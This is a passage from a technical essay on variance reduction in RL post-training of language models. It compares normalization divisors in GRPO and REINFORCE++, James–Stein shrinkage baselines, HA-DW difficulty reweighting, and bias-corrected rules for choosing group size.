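The first two rows suggest that GRPO memorized its 30 training problems. With 16 attempts at each new problem, the REINFORCE++ model solved 40% at least once, while the GRPO model solved almost none. But none of the four rows isolates the effect of the divisor. The first three appear to use the version that subtracts the batch mean, so the baseline changed too, and the fourth also uses a different estimate of the drift penalty. In a test of general chat, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt and GRPO scored 46.8 with four, so one answer per prompt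 was enough in that test. This result is also weak evidence about the effect of the divisor.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, with the group mean as the baseline in both cases. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation clearly beat dividing by the group's on Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters. The suggested reason is that the batch-wide divisor makes gradients smaller and so prevents excessive updates. The benefit would then come from step size rather than from removing bias.

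Hu, Liu and colleagues cite two later studies in support of batch-wide division. ScaleRL, a set of experiments that used 16,000 GPU-hours, found it "slightly superior". DLER found it more stable when training cuts off long answers. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that it is worse at 1.5 billion parameters, but show no clear difference at seven billion. The better divisor seems to depend on the model and the problems, and the differences are small.

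Normalizing across the batch does not always remove the group's influence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists both REINFORCE++ and GDPO under "two-step normalization", but GDPO standardizes within each group first. This alters the prompts' weights, and the batch-wide step does not restore them.

### Borrowing strength from other prompts

Batches usually contain many prompts but few answers to each. The statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 that separate averages are not the best estimates in this situation. When three or more means need estimating, pulling every sample mean toward a common value can reduce the total squared error. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, known as James–Stein shrinkage, to the baseline.

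Let $b_i$ be the leave-one-out baseline and $\bar m$ the average reward on the other prompts in the batch. The new baseline is a mixture,

$$(1-\lambda)\,b_i + \lambda\,\bar m$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Two variances determine the best mixture. The first, $v$, is the sampling variance of $b_i$, which equals the average reward variance within a prompt divided by $G-1$. The second, $\tau^2$, is the variance of expected reward across prompts. If the batch is large, $\bar m$ has little noise of its own, so the mixture's expected squared error is $(1-\lambda)^2 v + \lambda^2\tau^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

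$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v+\tau^2}$$

The batch average therefore gets more weight when groups are small or prompts are similar. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ equals $2/(G+1)$, which is 0.67 in groups of two and 0.22 in groups of eight.

The mixture is a biased estimate of a prompt's expected reward, but the gradient stays unbiased if the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored. If that answer's reward entered the baseline with a fixed weight $w$, the average update would shrink by the fraction $w$, as it does with the group mean. But the method calculates the weight $\lambda$ from rewards, so if the scored answer's reward also affected $\lambda$, the distortion would differ between prompts and no learning rate could undo it. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave the scored answer out of $b_i$, and its whole prompt out of both $\bar m$ and the calculation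 of $\lambda$.

Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, train a scheduler for image generators with a similar method that does not fully meet this condition. Their shrinkage baseline mixes two averages. They leave the scored reward out of both averages but use all the rewards to estimate the mixing weight, so their gradient is slightly biased. The bias should fade as the batch grows.

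Estimating $\lambda$ raises the small-sample problem again. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\tau^2$ from the spread of the group means, which also includes sampling noise. With evenly spread pass rates and groups of two, their formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.33, while the best value is 0.67. Their value would halve the baseline's squared error, and the best value would cut it by two thirds. The gradient is unbiased with either value, so using theirs only adds some noise.

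One trial compared the method with five other baselines by training a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Each training step used 64 questions, and the accuracies are averages over five seeds.

| Answers per question | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage baseline | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| Best of the other five | 54.8% | 56.5% | 58.3% |
| Worst of the other five | 53.7% | 55.3% | 57.2% |

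Shrinkage did best at every group size, though by less than a point. Its lead was smallest in groups of two, where the theory predicts the largest benefit, so chance probably accounts for some of the pattern. On larger models, shrinkage reduced the variance of the gradient by 11% to 67% compared with RLOO. It also helped with a reward model trained on human preferences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, a three-billion-parameter Llama model won 56.7% of comparisons when trained with shrinkage and 55.3% when trained with RLOO.

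Both RLOO and the shrinkage baseline give unbiased gradients, so these gains must come from lower noise. Part of the gain may come from unanimous groups. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong and the batch average is 0.5, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 gives a baseline of 0.2, and training makes all four answers less likely. Under RLOO, that group would contribute no gradient. A trainer who adopts shrinkage should keep unanimous groups, because skipping them would bias the update.

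### Reweighting by past difficulty

Yang and colleagues, who analysed the error in mixed groups, also designed a correction called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy across recent batches. For a group with pass rate $\hat p$, it multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda_{\text{scale}}\; e^{\pm|\hat p - C|}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ is a constant. If the group did worse than $C$, the sign is plus for right answers and minus for wrong ones. If it did better, the signs are reversed. With $C$ at 0.5, a lone right answer among eight gets 1.45 times its usual advantage, and each wrong answer gets 0.69 times.

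This does counteract the error within mixed groups. However, the formal guarantee holds only if $\lambda_{\text{scale}}$ falls in a range that depends on the prompt, but the method uses one value for all prompts.

Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to three training methods on three models. Average accuracy rose in all nine cases in both mathematics and programming, with gains of 0.9 to 2.9 points in mathematics. With GRPO on a four-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. In one benchmark, accuracy hardly changed on easy and medium problems but rose by 3.4 points on the hardest ones.

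They take this pattern as indirect evidence of the bias, but giving extra weight to hard prompts could produce it even if there were no bias to correct. On average, the mean-centred update already gives prompts the right relative weights, because the rarity of mixed groups offsets the error within them. HA-DW changes those weights. With groups of eight and $C$ at 0.5, adding it to GRPO raises the weight of a 10% prompt relative to a 50% prompt from 1.25 to 1.62.

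It does the same for a prompt with a 90% pass rate. HA-DW shrinks the advantages of right answers on easy prompts, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' description of it as reducing the exploitation of such prompts. But it enlarges the advantages of the rare wrong answers, which produce most of the average push on an easy prompt.

The HA-DW formula also keeps reweighting updates as groups grow, whereas a small-sample correction would fade. The error in mixed groups vanishes, but the gap between $\hat p$ and $C$ does not. For a prompt with a 10% success rate in a very large group, HA-DW would still multiply the average update by about 1.4, with almost no error left to correct. It therefore changes the objective at every group size.

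An ablation by Yang and colleagues suggests that the history matters less than the reweighting. Replacing the running estimate $C$ with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave accuracies of 48.1%, 47.8% and 48.0%, so fixed thresholds produced 59% to 73% of the gain.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the scale of advantages holds back hard prompts. In its training runs with groups of eight, hard prompts produced a usable update in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. GRPO's division enlarged the updates from hard prompts by about 17% more than those from easy prompts. Hard prompts were at a disadvantage mainly because their groups were seldom mixed. HA-DW does not address this directly, since it leaves advantages in unanimous groups at zero.

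### Removing the bias from an estimated ratio

The clearest trial of a direct bias correction concerns the choice of group size and does not alter any advantages. Gong and colleagues need the ratio $c_3/c_1$ to find the group size that makes the leave-one-out update least noisy, where $c_1$ measures how much the true gradients vary across prompts. They estimate $c_1$ and $c_3$ from a pilot sample of $b$ prompts with $g$ answers each.

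The simplest estimate of $c_1$ is the variance of the prompts' estimated gradients. Those gradients also differ because of sampling noise, so the estimate is too high on average by

$$\frac{c_2}{g} + \frac{c_3}{g(g-1)}$$

where $c_2$ is the noise that would remain with a perfect baseline. The bias can be enormous. On the DAPO problems, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are each more than 500 times $c_1$, so with eight answers per prompt the estimate averages about 78 times the true value. The rule would then choose groups of about four, when the best size is 24.

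Gong and colleagues can remove this bias exactly, because they can also estimate $c_2$ and $c_3$. But the corrected estimate is a small difference between two large, noisy numbers, and it no longer has the bias that kept the ratio's denominator away from zero. If the true $c_1$ is 1 and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 10, the estimate is right on average but negative about 46% of the time, which makes the ratio meaningless. At other times it is barely above zero and the ratio is huge. In both cases the rule picks the largest group size allowed.

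This harm depends on the maximum. For the DAPO problems, groups of 64 would raise the squared error of the update by an estimated 4%, and groups of 512 by an estimated 79%.

Their solution is to keep the corrected estimates and allow for their uncertainty. The part of the update's error that depends on group size is proportional to $c_1 G + c_3/(G-1)$. The pessimistic rule replaces any negative estimate of $c_1$ with zero, adds a multiple $k$ of the standard error to the estimated total, and picks the group size with the lowest result. A slightly more cautious version has a simple solution:

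$$G = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\tilde c_3 + k\,\text{se}(\tilde c_3)}{\max(\tilde c_1, 0) + k\,\text{se}(\tilde c_1)}}$$

The tildes mark corrected estimates, and "se" denotes their standard errors. When the pilot sample estimates $c_1$ imprecisely, the standard error of that estimate keeps the denominator away from zero. When the pilot is large, the standard errors shrink and the rule approaches the ordinary corrected rule. This method uses the jackknife only to estimate the standard errors.

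Gong and colleagues tested the rules on seven reasoning tasks with 30 combinations of pilot sizes. With small pilots, the corrected rule produced the noisiest updates. With large pilots, it did about as well as the pessimistic rule, while bias still hurt the uncorrected rule's performance unless each prompt had many answers. The pessimistic rule had the lowest average error in 27 of the 30 combinations.

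The training runs compared the pessimistic rule only with fixed group sizes, so they do not show whether the choice of estimator affects the finished model. The rule added 7% to 10% to training time. In mathematics, its 0.7-point lead over the best fixed size could be due to chance. In programming, it had the highest average pass rate on all three benchmarks.

The same instability could affect attempts to correct advantages. A trainer with a noisy reward model might subtract the estimated noise variance from each group's reward variance before using the result to scale the advantages. When the answers are almost equally good, that result would be zero or close to it, which makes the division unstable.
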